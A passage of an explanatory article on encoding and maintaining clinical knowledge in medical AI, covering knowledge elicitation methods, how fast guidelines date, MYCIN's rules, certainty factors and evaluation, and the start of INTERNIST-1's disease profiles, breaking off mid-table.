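# How clinicians' knowledge is encoded, maintained and updated in medical AI systems

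## How clinicians' knowledge is put into a computer, and how fast it dates

Medical AI systems are programs that help with clinical work such as making a diagnosis, choosing a treatment or checking a prescription. They need clinicians' knowledge of which findings point to which disease, how strongly, and what to do next. Since the 1970s, developers have tried to supply that knowledge by interviewing specialists, compiling figures from the medical literature, asking experts for probabilities and rewriting published guidelines as code. More recently they have turned to large language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and store their medical knowledge in numerical weights, where nobody can read it entry by entry. With any of these methods, the knowledge has to be in a form the program can use, and it has to stay correct as medicine, hospitals and software change.

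Both difficulties are easiest to see in the oldest kind of system, the knowledge-based or expert system, because a person can read everything in it.

### A system of three rules

Shadbolt, in *Eliciting Expertise*, gives a miniature example in the style of MYCIN, the 1970s infectious-disease program that made the trouble of acquiring expertise familiar. With units added, it runs:

- If the white blood cell count is below 2,500 per microlitre, the patient has a low white cell count.
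- If the temperature is above 101 °F, the patient has a fever.
- If the patient has a fever and a low white cell count, the patient has a gram-negative infection.

Gram-negative bacteria are a large group, including *E. coli*, that lose a violet dye in a standard laboratory stain. The rules are simplified for teaching and would be unsafe to use on a ward, but they show how the parts of a real system fit together.

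The three rules form a knowledge base, the store of medical facts and judgments that the program reasons with. A separate piece of software, the inference program, applies the rules to a patient and contains no medical knowledge itself. Given a temperature of 102 and a white cell count of 1,900, it applies the first two rules and adds "fever" and "low white cell count" to the facts about the patient. The third rule then applies as well. The inference program could also work backwards from a suspected gram-negative infection, looking up which rule would establish it and prompting for the temperature and the count.

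Knowledge is easier to update when it is kept separate from the inference program. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, traces the idea to DENDRAL, an earlier program that worked out chemical structures from instrument readings. DENDRAL's programmers had written the atomic weights of common elements into executable code, so somebody had to edit the code for each new element or isotope. After they moved the weights into simple lists of data, adding one was trivial. In the same way, a hospital that prefers to count 100.4 °F as a fever can change one number in the toy system without changing the inference program.

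A knowledge engineer questions the physician and writes the rules. Knowledge acquisition means getting problem-solving knowledge into the program from any source, including textbooks and patient records. Elicitation is the part of acquisition in which the engineer gets a person to state what they know. Knowledge maintenance covers all changes after the first version, such as correcting the fever threshold, adding a rule about viral infections, or retiring a rule when a better test becomes available.

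### Why expertise is hard to obtain

A physician could dictate these three rules in a minute. Dictating enough rules to match her own judgment would be much harder, because she can no longer put much of that judgment into words. Shadbolt explains that, with practice, knowledge that experts once learned as explicit statements becomes routine, until a complex decision feels like a hunch. When an engineer asks how they do it, they answer that they don't know, or that it was obviously the right thing to do. Experts also reach valid decisions and then give spurious reasons for them. An engineer who trusts such a reason will write the wrong condition into the rule, and the mistake will show only with a patient for whom the real reason and the stated one lead to different decisions.

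Experts often state their knowledge too loosely for a program to use. Physicians talk to each other about a "low count" or a patient who "looks septic", and their colleagues fill in the rest. Vlaanderen (1990), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, points out that experts seldom have to spell out their knowledge for a listener who, like a computer, shares none of their background. For a program, they have to specify that "low" means below 2,500, which cells to count, and how recent the blood sample must be. Simplifying for a layperson does not help either, because the vocabulary an expert uses with a novice is probably inadequate for solving problems at a high level, according to *Knowledge Engineering*.

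The engineer is that novice. An engineer who has never heard that influenza and dengue can also cause a fever with a low white cell count has no reason to ask about them, so the third rule will go into the knowledge base without its most important exception. *Knowledge Engineering* places the hardest part of the work at the start, when the engineer has to help the expert divide up and name the subject before either knows what the program will require.

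Another difficulty is assigning probabilities. The third rule gives none for its conclusion, but a physician would want to include one. Shadbolt holds that even expert physicians cannot assess probabilities accurately in their own field, because people give too little weight to how common a disease is, favor the ends and middle of the scale, and stay close to their first guess. Experts may also disagree with one another or have reasons to withhold what they know. Vlaanderen notes that in the early academic projects the expert belonged to the team and shared the credit, while companies in the 1980s often wanted a system that would partly replace the expert.

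### Ways of asking

Most engineers begin with an interview. In a structured interview, the engineer plans the session and keeps to a short list of probes, each with a purpose. Shadbolt's list includes "Why would you do that?", which turns an assertion into a rule, and "What if it were not the case that…?", which brings out what happens when a condition fails. For the toy system, asking whether fever with a low count always means gram-negative infection should prompt the expert to name influenza and dengue as other causes. The method gives orderly transcripts and covers general principles well, but it recovers only what the expert can put into words.

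Thinking aloud captures more of the routine part. In this method, called protocol analysis, the physician describes what she is doing as she works through a case, and the engineer records her and later analyses the transcript. The transcript can show the order in which she looks at things, when she drops a hypothesis, and whether she works the way she says she does. But sessions take so long that an engineer can cover only a handful of cases, and talking can disturb her performance, just as attending to every movement can disturb a driver's. To avoid this disturbance, a colleague can supply the commentary while she works.

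In card sorting, the engineer writes the names of, say, twenty infections on cards and asks the physician to sort them into piles, label the piles, and then sort the cards again on a different principle. She might sort by type of organism, then by effect on the white cell count, then by where patients catch the disease. In Shadbolt's example, a geologist sorts 18 igneous rocks seven times, using criteria such as grain size, colour and silica content, after which most of the rocks have a distinct combination of labels. The resulting rules are clumsy (the one for andesite has seven conditions, several of them redundant), but the sorting often reveals distinctions that the expert had never consciously set out. Experts tend to distrust such exercises. Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, tried card sorting, an interview and a game of twenty questions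 with specialists in industrial lighting, and Shadbolt cites their work to warn that an expert's opinion of a technique is no guide to its value.

The repertory grid, a technique from the psychology of personality, elicits distinctions more directly. The engineer presents three items and asks how two of them are alike but differ from the third. Shown typhoid, dengue and pneumococcal pneumonia, a physician may answer that typhoid and dengue tend to lower the white cell count while the pneumonia raises it. She then rates every other infection on that scale, and the engineer offers three more items, continuing until the physician has no new distinctions to add. A statistical program then groups the items with similar ratings. In Shadbolt's demonstration with planets, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune grouped together at about 80% similarity, so the ratings revealed the class of gas giants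 although none of the questions were about it. A related technique, laddering, builds a hierarchy by asking for examples of a class, alternatives to an example, and what several examples have in common.

All of these methods can work with a single expert. The Delphi panel, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, deals with disagreement among several experts. Each panellist rates a list of statements without knowing who else is on the panel or how any individual voted. They might, for instance, rate from one to nine how strongly a fever with a low count suggests gram-negative infection. The organiser returns a summary of the ratings, and everyone rates again, usually for two or three rounds. Because the panel is anonymous, a senior professor can't settle the matter by rank. The panel measures agreement about statements already written, so it is better at weighing rules than at discovering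 them, and convergence may reflect a wish to conform as much as better judgment.

### What the comparisons found

A group at Nottingham University tested several of these methods against each other from the late 1980s. *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) compared structured interviews, thinking aloud, card sorting and laddering, using eight experts in classifying flint artefacts and eight in classifying pottery. Each expert did an interview or thought aloud, then did a card sort or laddering. The researchers rewrote the results as if-then rules in plain English and calculated the number of conditions obtained per minute spent on the session, transcription and coding. By this measure, thinking aloud was the least efficient method.

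That measure puts techniques that rely on open-ended talk at a disadvantage, because a rambling transcript takes longer to code than a set of labelled piles. Automatic transcription would probably narrow the gap today. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999) review the whole series in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*, and also credit thinking aloud with capturing knowledge that was difficult to get in other ways. The ranking seems to hold in medicine. In *Laddering*, Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues (1994) tested the four techniques on the diagnosis of acute abdominal conditions, with 32 final-year medical students as the experts, and laddering was the most productive.

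All the methods missed a lot, which matters more than the differences between them. In an experiment on identifying rocks, what 32 geology students said was compared with a complete answer key. Together, the students covered the field well, but each stated only about 30% of it on average. Those who thought aloud still made very few wrong identifications, so they were using knowledge that they did not express. A project that relies on one specialist and a few sessions should therefore expect large gaps. Reading the resulting knowledge base may not reveal them, because Burton and colleagues also found that people who knew nothing about a field could build plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone.

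Knowledge engineers also miss some of the knowledge that experts provide. Shadbolt and colleagues describe an experiment in which experienced knowledge engineers had three hours to turn two transcripts of diagnostic interviews, with a doctor's comments, into a knowledge base on respiratory disease. Of the 55 who agreed to take part, 29 returned usable work. Eleven worked without guidance, nine received a detailed model of how diagnosis proceeds, and nine received a general scheme for dividing knowledge into layers. The unguided group identified 75% of the 20 diseases, against 55% with the diagnostic model and 50% with the general scheme. The groups were small and the models may have been unfamiliar, so this is weak evidence against modelling. The experiment gives stronger evidence that engineers miss knowledge, because even the best group extracted only 41% of the available pieces, all of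 which were in the transcripts.

A more sophisticated questioning technique does not necessarily yield better rules. In *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems*, Nicholson (1992) had volunteers express what they knew through a repertory grid and by describing a minimal set of examples. The two methods produced equally accurate knowledge bases, but the grid required more effort from the volunteers.

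### Feigenbaum's bottleneck

In 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped to build DENDRAL, called knowledge acquisition the "critical bottleneck" in building expert systems. He argued that experts perform well because they know a great deal about their own subject, whereas earlier researchers had looked for general methods of reasoning that would suit any problem. If he was right, a team can build a system only as fast as it can obtain the knowledge. Nicholson, who says the phrase had become a cliché by 1992, gives three practical causes of the bottleneck: acquisition comes early and holds up the tasks after it, a useful system needs large amounts of knowledge, and the process is slow.

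Feigenbaum's remedy was to make knowledge acquisition more automatic, so that it depended less on one engineer interviewing one expert. Stanford researchers tried this with two programs. Meta-DENDRAL derived new rules from examples of chemical data, without interviews, and TEIRESIAS let a specialist correct a system's rules while looking at a case the system had got wrong. Many other tools followed, and Nicholson reports that a 1989 survey listed 65.

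Software that questions experts directly should help a great deal if they have the rules ready and the engineer merely slows the transfer. Vlaanderen instead attributed the difficulty to a mismatch between human knowledge, which is partly tacit and tied to situations, and the complete formal statements that a program needs. Shadbolt likewise came to regard the idea of mining knowledge from an expert's head as naive, and preferred to describe the work as building a model. The limited experimental evidence favours their view. Shadbolt and colleagues report that software versions of the elicitation techniques did no better than pen and paper.

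### How fast medical knowledge dates

Once a rule is in the computer, it starts to go out of date, and clinical guidelines offer the best measure of how fast. A guideline is a set of recommendations for care that a professional or public body publishes and revises from time to time. *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations*, a 2013 study protocol, describes how researchers decide that a recommendation is out of date. They survey clinical experts, repeat the original literature searches, identify new studies that could force a change, and judge each recommendation against them. They can then calculate how long recommendations stay valid, much as a medical trial calculates how long patients survive.

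The best-known early estimate of how fast guidelines date is by Paul Shekelle and colleagues, who examined 17 guidelines from a US government agency. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (2006), no more than 90% were still valid after 3.6 years and about half were outdated after 5.8, so the researchers advised reassessing every guideline every three years. Systematic reviews, which pool the studies on a question and underlie many guidelines, age at a similar rate. In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (2007), Shojania, Sampson and colleagues followed 100 reviews and found that the median time until new evidence called for an update was 5.5 years. For 7% of the reviews, that evidence already existed on the day of publication.

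Single recommendations last longer than whole guidelines, since one outdated recommendation can be enough to make a guideline outdated. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* (2015) sampled 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines and found that 25 of them (22%) potentially needed an update after roughly four to five years. At that rate, a knowledge base of 1,000 guideline rules would need about one revision a week. Finding the rules that need revision is a larger task than revising them. The exhaustive search for the Spanish guidelines returned 39,136 references, of which 69 mattered to the sampled recommendations.

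Guideline bodies are themselves late in updating their advice. *Updated recommendations* (2014) examined nine partially updated guidelines from NICE, the body that issues national guidance in England, and found a median of 7.2 years between versions (range 4.3 to 9.0). An earlier analysis had put the median lifespan of NICE guidelines at 60 months, or five years. The samples differ, so the gap between the two figures does not measure the delay, but a program that accurately copies the current guideline may well contain out-of-date advice.

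The newest of these measurements, *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024), tracked 1,182 recommendations in 26 NICE guidelines from March 2020 to August 2022. These were "living" guidelines, meaning that staff searched for new evidence every week and revised individual recommendations as soon as they had reason to. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, but more than half of the recommendations dealt with how to run services, and most were based on committee consensus. Advice about drugs, which is closer to what a medical AI system would hold, lasted a median of 335 days, and the 58 treatment recommendations based on quantitative evidence lasted a median of 205. COVID-19 was a new disease under intense study, so these figures are at the fast end of the range. Even with a standing expert panel and weekly searches, NICE needed an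 average of 29 days to get from a decision to a published update. Researchers have since used dated revisions of this kind to test whether language models follow current advice or the advice they learned in training.

### Medicine, the hospital and the software

Survival studies of guidelines mainly capture changes in medicine itself. McFarlane and colleagues list what prompts NICE to act: a relevant new study, a shift in policy or law, the withdrawal of a drug or a serious safety warning, or data showing that the disease is behaving differently. In the toy system, a study might show that 2,500 is the wrong threshold, or a new rapid test might identify the organism directly and make the third rule pointless. Such changes are hard to keep up with, but journals and agencies announce them, so a knowledge engineer who reads enough will find out about them.

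A hospital's practice can also change even when medical knowledge has not. Its antibiotic committee may switch the first-choice drug because local bacteria have become resistant to the old one, or its wards may replace oral thermometers with ear thermometers that read slightly differently. A rule that is right in one hospital can therefore be wrong in another nearby. These changes are recorded in committee minutes and purchasing records rather than journals, so keeping the rules current depends on someone in the hospital who knows about both the decision and the rules it affects.

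Changes to the codes and programs that surround the system and feed it data can also cause errors. If the laboratory starts to report white cells in thousands per microlitre, a normal count arrives as 7.0 instead of 7,000. The first rule still compares the number with 2,500, so the system classifies every patient as having a low white cell count. A physician reviewing the knowledge base will find nothing wrong, because the rule is still medically sound and only the unit of the incoming number has changed. Keeping knowledge separate from code makes medical revisions easy but does not prevent this kind of error. Testing the whole system after each change to anything connected to it helps catch such errors.

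Staff would notice that failure within hours, since a warning would appear for every patient with a fever. If the thermometers began to send Celsius instead, the program would never detect a fever or issue a warning, because a reading such as 39.5 is below the threshold of 101. Clinicians would have little reason to report the missing warnings, since they would not know to expect them.

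## MYCIN: interviewing specialists to write rules

The toy system of three rules imitates MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built to advise physicians on antibiotics for bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and later for meningitis. Patients with these infections often need drugs before the laboratory can identify the organism, so MYCIN had to work out from partial results which organisms were likely or dangerous enough to treat. It worked backwards from that question, asking the physician for facts as its rules required them. The knowledge base grew to about 500 rules, as van Melle reported in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (1978).

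### Entering a rule

*Knowledge Engineering* reproduces a session from 1974 in which a user added RULE200. The user typed four conditions in ordinary English: the organism is a gram-negative rod, it is anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), it came from the blood, and it probably entered the body through the gastrointestinal tract. The rule's conclusion was that the organism is probably a *Bacteroides*, a type of bacteria that normally lives in the gut. The program prompted for a certainty on a scale of 1 to 10, and the user typed 9.

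The program translated the entry into LISP, the language MYCIN was written in, then translated the code back into English and printed it for approval. The printed version had five conditions instead of four because MYCIN stored an organism's stain and shape separately, which split "gram-negative rod" in two. It ended with "strongly suggestive evidence (.9)" for *Bacteroides*, and the user typed YES. This step let someone who could not read LISP catch the program's misreadings before the rule took effect, but it could not detect medical errors in the rule itself.

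### Certainty factors

The .9 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Attached to a rule, it measures how much the conditions should strengthen belief in the conclusion. The team asked specialists how much more strongly they believed a conclusion once they knew that the conditions held. For evidence in favor, the answer roughly corresponds to

certainty factor = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

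or the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If *Bacteroides* was 20% likely before and 92% likely after, the factor is 0.72 / 0.80 = .9.

When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combines them as

*x* + *y* × (1 − *x*)

so that the second rule removes its share of the doubt left by the first. Van Melle prints another rule, RULE036, which gives .6 for *Bacteroides* when the organism is a gram-negative anaerobic rod, whatever its source. If both rules apply, the result is .6 + .9 × .4 = .96. Doubt about a condition weakens the rule. In a consultation that van Melle reproduces, the physician enters the gut as the portal of entry with a certainty of only 6 out of 10. MYCIN multiplies a rule's factor by that of its least certain condition, so RULE200 would contribute .9 × .6 = .54, and the total would fall to about .82.

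These numbers look like probabilities but do not behave like them. Ten rules of .3 each combine to give .97, even if all ten reflect the same underlying fact. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, the team came to see its attempt to justify the factors by probability theory as flawed. The factors also mixed an organism's likelihood with the danger of leaving it untreated. But the team found that the advice did not depend on precise values, and that experts needed only four or five levels of strength. This partly answers Shadbolt's worry that physicians judge probabilities badly, at least for a program that only has to decide which group of organisms to treat.

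### Six steps, repeated

Once the team had settled on a vocabulary for infections, most of the work with specialists followed a cycle:

1. The specialist tells the knowledge engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer changes the knowledge base.
3. The engineer reruns old cases.
4. If an old case now goes wrong, the engineer discusses it with the specialist and they return to step 1.
5. The specialist tries the revised system on new cases until a problem appears.
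6. If a substantial number of new cases produce no problem, they stop. Otherwise they return to step 1.

The third step protects earlier work from later changes. The team kept an indexed library of cases, ran them in batches overnight and recorded every difference in the advice. This method reveals side effects only for the kinds of patient in the library. The team also counted how often each rule succeeded, and found some that never did. A few of these covered rare circumstances and were worth keeping, but others contained transcription errors, so somebody had to check each one.

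The team had started with two assumptions that would have made the cycle easier, and had to qualify both. One was that rules were independent enough for an expert to write a new one without reading the rest. In practice some experts wanted to see similar rules first, mainly because they found it hard to choose a certainty factor in isolation. Suppose one finding already supports a diagnosis at .2 and another at .8. An expert who thinks a new finding is nearly as telling as the stronger of them can settle on .8, but only after seeing the existing rules. When several experts contributed, the best arrangement the team found was to put one person, a knowledge base "czar", in charge of keeping the whole consistent. (A later method, ripple-down rules, ties each new rule to an earlier one as an exception.)

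Specialists also needed to know how the program used their rules, contrary to the team's assumption. MYCIN disregarded any conclusion with a certainty of .2 or less, to spare physicians questions about remote possibilities. Two rules that each gave .1 for *Streptococcus* combined to give .1 + .1 × .9 = .19, so the organism stayed off the list of possible causes. A specialist who did not know about the threshold could enter two medically reasonable rules and see no effect. Some rule authors therefore chose their numbers with the threshold in mind, so part of what looks like medical judgment in the knowledge base is an adjustment to the software.

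### Correcting a rule from a case

Feigenbaum's bottleneck was by then a familiar complaint at Stanford, and the six-step cycle was slow. TEIRESIAS was meant to let the specialist do much of this work without an engineer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) gives an example in which MYCIN had attributed a patient's infection to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and named two organisms MYCIN had missed, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus*.

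TEIRESIAS began with MYCIN's wrong answer and displayed the rule that had produced it. RULE184 gives weak evidence (.3) for *Pseudomonas* when the organism is a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen and its broader category is unknown. The expert replied that the rule was right but that MYCIN should have identified the category as Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. TEIRESIAS then displayed two rules that could have established this, one for infections caught in hospital and one for meningitis in very young infants, and marked the condition on which each had failed. The expert agreed that neither rule fitted the patient, so a rule had to be missing.

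By this point the expert's task had narrowed from an open question about bacteremia to supplying a rule that concluded "Enterobacteriaceae" and applied to this patient. He typed that a primary bacteremia with a culture from a normally sterile site suggests Enterobacteriaceae (.8). TEIRESIAS matched keywords instead of parsing sentences, so it turned his two lines into four conditions, two of them spurious. He corrected them in a short exchange.

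TEIRESIAS next compared the new rule, RULE383, with a rule model, a statistical summary of the existing rules on the same subject. Most rules about an organism's category that included the site of the culture and the type of infection also included the portal of entry, but RULE383 did not. TEIRESIAS proposed adding "the portal of entry is the gastrointestinal tract", and the expert accepted. The program had taken "gastrointestinal" from this patient's record, which guaranteed that the rule would still fit the case. Davis acknowledges that the right condition might be more general. The model also summarized only six rules, so the pattern was weak evidence for narrowing a new one.

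Finally, TEIRESIAS stored the rule with its author, date and patient, and reran the consultation using the answers already on file. The new rule corrected three errors. *Pseudomonas* disappeared because the category was now known, and *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* appeared because an existing rule that needed the category could now apply.

Davis staged the demonstration by deleting a rule to create the fault and playing the expert himself. It shows that the mechanism works when a single rule is missing and the user knows the program very well. Davis considered the method suited to the late stages of a project, because early on whole areas of the subject are missing and there is little for a rule model to summarize. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, the infectious-disease specialists never used the whole of TEIRESIAS routinely. The team found it easier to build tools for engineers than for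 experts, and concluded that it had underestimated how much an expert must know about the whole system to change part of it.

### Checking rules against each other

Some errors can be found by comparing rules with each other, without testing them on a patient case. EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN with the medical knowledge removed so that other teams could add their own, compared each new rule with the existing rules on the same subject. It reported a contradiction when two rules had the same conditions but conflicting conclusions, and subsumption when two rules had the same conclusion and the conditions of one included all the conditions of the other.

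RULE036 and RULE200 are an example of subsumption. Every organism that satisfies RULE200 is a gram-negative anaerobic rod, so it also satisfies RULE036. If a knowledge base holds both rules, the program counts the stain, the shape and the oxygen result twice, and reaches .96. Software can detect the overlap, but only the specialist knows whether .96 is correct. It is correct if she meant RULE200 to add to RULE036. If she meant .9 to be her total confidence, RULE200 should carry only .75, since .6 + .75 × .4 = .9.

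Missing rules are harder to find. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a checker for ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials. The checker collects all the rules that set a given value, lists every combination of their conditions, and looks for combinations with no rule, duplicate rules or conflicting rules. In the paper's example, the dose of the drug cytoxan depends on three yes-or-no conditions, which give eight combinations: whether the blood counts call for a lower dose, whether this is the first cycle of treatment, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation. The checker found two rules that duplicated each other, two that gave different doses for the same situation, and two combinations with no rule. For a missing rule, it drafted the conditions and left the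 dose for the oncologist to fill in.

While the team was building ONCOCIN, the checker found rules that the oncologist had overlooked. An expert had to review its output, because it went through every combination of values and so also proposed rules for impossible patients, such as pregnant men. The method suits ONCOCIN because every value there is certain. In a system that uses certainty factors, it is often unclear what counts as a conflict, since one rule for a diagnosis and another against it may both be sound.

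Even with such tools, adding a rule took hours. Bennett and Engelmore (1981), in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, estimate about four hours per rule for the 170 rules of SACON, an engineering adviser. CLOT, a system for diagnosing bleeding disorders, took about one hour per rule for some 60 rules, and three days in all. The editing tools had improved by then, but CLOT's knowledge came from a third-year medical student and no specialist had refined it, so the lower figure covers only a first draft.

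### The blinded evaluation

An early evaluation of MYCIN's advice on bacteremia was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from a computer and also disagreed among themselves. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, addressed the first problem by hiding the source of the advice. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital, making sure to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous disease. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty members, an infectious-disease fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, then put all ten prescriptions for each case into a standard format and a random order. Eight specialists from other institutions rated each prescription as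 equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
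| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and the evaluation covered only ten patients. The result supports the claim that MYCIN matched the Stanford specialists, who averaged 55.5%, but not that it surpassed them. The modest scores for all participants also show how much experts disagreed. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it recommended penicillin alone for meningococcal meningitis, and four of the eight evaluators had chosen the same treatment. MYCIN also recommended few drugs. Like MYCIN, the physicians who treated the patients never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six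 of those one drug or none would have been enough.

Yu and colleagues credit MYCIN's performance partly to a knowledge base that was more detailed on meningitis than most physicians' knowledge, and partly to frequent updates. For one patient, MYCIN recommended a drug combination that had appeared only in recent issues of specialty journals.

### Why it stayed out of the hospital

According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the team mostly stopped developing MYCIN's infectious-disease knowledge base in 1977, before the evaluation appeared, and retired it in 1978 without ever trying the system on the wards as planned.

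MYCIN took too much effort to use for what it offered. Physicians had to type answers to some 50 or 60 questions per consultation, and the number rose as the knowledge base grew. Some of the answers were already stored on other computers in the same building, but MYCIN had no connection to them. Physicians could not enter an important fact until the program reached the relevant question. Most would rather have phoned a specialist. MYCIN also ran only on expensive research computers and covered only a few infections. Physicians at a teaching hospital did not particularly want help with antibiotics.

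The project also ran short of money. Medical funders wanted a finished product, and after three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, only the computer science side found new grants. The medical collaborators were moving on at about the same time. The slow work of acquiring rules helped keep MYCIN narrow, but it does little to explain why the program went unused, because the team had already obtained knowledge good enough to match specialists on meningitis.

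### The reasons behind the rules

The knowledge base also seemed useful for teaching. William Clancey built a program called GUIDON to tutor medical students with MYCIN's rules, and found that it could show a student a rule but could not justify it. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) argues that the knowledge base had never included the specialists' reasons for the rules, and that without those reasons the rules would be hard to modify for anyone but the people who wrote them.

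One of his examples is the rule that a child under eight should not receive tetracycline. The drug binds in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule contains only the age and the prohibition. A physician who knows the reason can break the rule when an infection threatens the child's life, because stained teeth are a smaller harm. She could also see that the rule might not apply to a new drug of the same family that did not bind in bone. A maintainer who had only the rule could not tell whether the harm was cosmetic or fatal, or which related drugs the rule covered.

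RULE535 is harder to read. It gives weak evidence for two organisms, pneumococcus (.3) and *E. coli* (.2), if five conditions hold:

- the infection is meningitis;
- only circumstantial evidence is available;
- the meningitis is bacterial;
- the patient is older than 17;
- the patient is an alcoholic.

Only the last condition, alcoholism, is the medical evidence the rule is about. Alcoholics are more likely to inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, and they have lower resistance to infection. The first three conditions set the context and control the order in which MYCIN works through its questions. The age condition stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic.

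Suppose a hospital admits a 16-year-old who drinks heavily. RULE535 will not apply, and a new maintainer has to decide whether to lower the age threshold. The rule does not show whether the threshold came from a study of patients or was chosen to avoid an awkward question. If the maintainer assumes it came from research, she will leave it alone, and the program will not account for a real risk factor. Clancey's argument holds for this rule, since one sentence explaining the threshold would have settled the question.

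The MYCIN team knew that the reasons for rules were being lost. Davis recalls that experts on the project were sometimes astonished by old rules that seemed to make little sense, so TEIRESIAS required a reason for every new rule. The reason recorded for RULE383 is that the system had failed to conclude the category, which let RULE184 reach a wrong identity. This explains why the program needed the rule, but not why bacteria that enter the blood from the gut are likely to be Enterobacteriaceae, which a later physician would want to know before changing the rule.

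One argument against recording the reasons behind rules is that MYCIN matched specialists without storing any. Clancey also found that physicians asked to justify rules they believed in often could not, or gave slow and tentative answers. He concedes that recording such knowledge could take considerable time and turn the expert into "a taxonomist of his own knowledge". His evidence about modifying rules comes from one project's experience, and he did not measure how long newcomers take to change a rule. Still, to rebuild the knowledge base as NEOMYCIN, a version that kept medical facts apart from diagnostic strategy, he needed many hours with the people who had written the rules to work out what the rules were for.

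Clancey's last example is coccidioidal meningitis, a fungal disease that people in California normally caught by visiting the San Joaquin Valley. One year, unusual winds carried the fungus to the San Francisco area, and cases appeared in patients who had not been to the valley. A physician who knew how the infection spreads could explain these cases, but a program that had only a rule linking the disease to travel would have had no basis for suggesting the diagnosis.

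## INTERNIST-1 and QMR: disease profiles compiled from the literature

Clancey criticized MYCIN for leaving out the causes behind its rules. A team at the University of Pittsburgh had started with causal knowledge in the early 1970s but abandoned it. Jack Myers, a former chairman of medicine there, wanted a computer to help with diagnosis across all of internal medicine, a much larger field than the infections MYCIN covered. His reasons, given in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, were that the field had outgrown any one person's memory and that busy physicians often failed to think of an unusual disease even when they knew the facts that pointed to it.

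Myers began by working through dozens of clinicopathological cases, which are difficult published cases in which an expert reasons to a diagnosis before a pathologist reveals the answer. He explained each step to Harry Pople, a computer scientist. Pople's first program used the anatomy and physiology Myers mentioned, but it was slow and often got stuck in loops. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference*, recalls that its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. If a patient had two diseases, or a finding that no disease explained, the program kept searching for a single explanation and never reached an answer. Myers decided that the program contained too much detail, since physicians know where the liver is but seldom have to reason from its location. After about a year, the team replaced the causal model with lists of findings, and the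 new program became INTERNIST-1.

### Building a profile

A disease profile lists the findings that occur in a disease, including symptoms, examination signs, test results and risk factors, with numbers for how strongly each finding is linked to the disease. Myers chose the published literature as his standard, although a knowledge engineer could have interviewed him, since he had a photographic memory and other physicians brought him their most baffling cases. A finding went into a profile only if two separate groups had reported it from patients they had observed themselves.

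Volunteers, including senior medical students and resident physicians, did much of the reading. A volunteer chose a disease that had no profile and read about it in textbooks and then in 50 to 250 journal articles, which typically took two to four weeks of full-time work. The volunteer listed the findings that met the two-group rule, using the program's existing names for them where possible, and asked specialists about gaps and contradictions. The average draft had 85 findings and 8 to 10 links to related diseases, such as complications. Myers then led a seminar in which the team compared the draft with the profiles of similar diseases and questioned anything that looked inconsistent.

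In *INTERNIST-1*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) report over 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings after 15 person-years of work. That is only about a week and a half per profile, so either the early profiles were quicker to build or the total leaves out some of the volunteers' time. By 2010, Miller estimated that the whole effort, including maintenance, had taken about 50 person-years.

### Three numbers and a score

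Each finding in a profile has two numbers. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measures how strongly a physician who sees the finding should suspect the disease. Frequency, from 1 to 5, measures how often patients with the disease have the finding. A third number, import, is the same for every disease and measures how important it is to explain the finding in any patient. Loss of appetite has an import of 1, and a massively enlarged spleen has an import of 5.

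Contributors could work out frequencies by counting cases in the literature. Evoking strengths were harder to determine, because an article about a disease describes patients who have it and does not show how often the same finding has some other cause. The strengths therefore came mainly from the judgment of Myers and other senior clinicians. Once about half the knowledge base existed, contributors could also compare a new evoking strength with those of other diseases that cause the same finding.

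The program converts the numbers into points on scales that rise steeply:

| Number | Evoking strength: points if the finding is present | Frequency: points if the finding is absent | Import: points if the disease does not explain the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Too common to suggest a disease: +1 | | |
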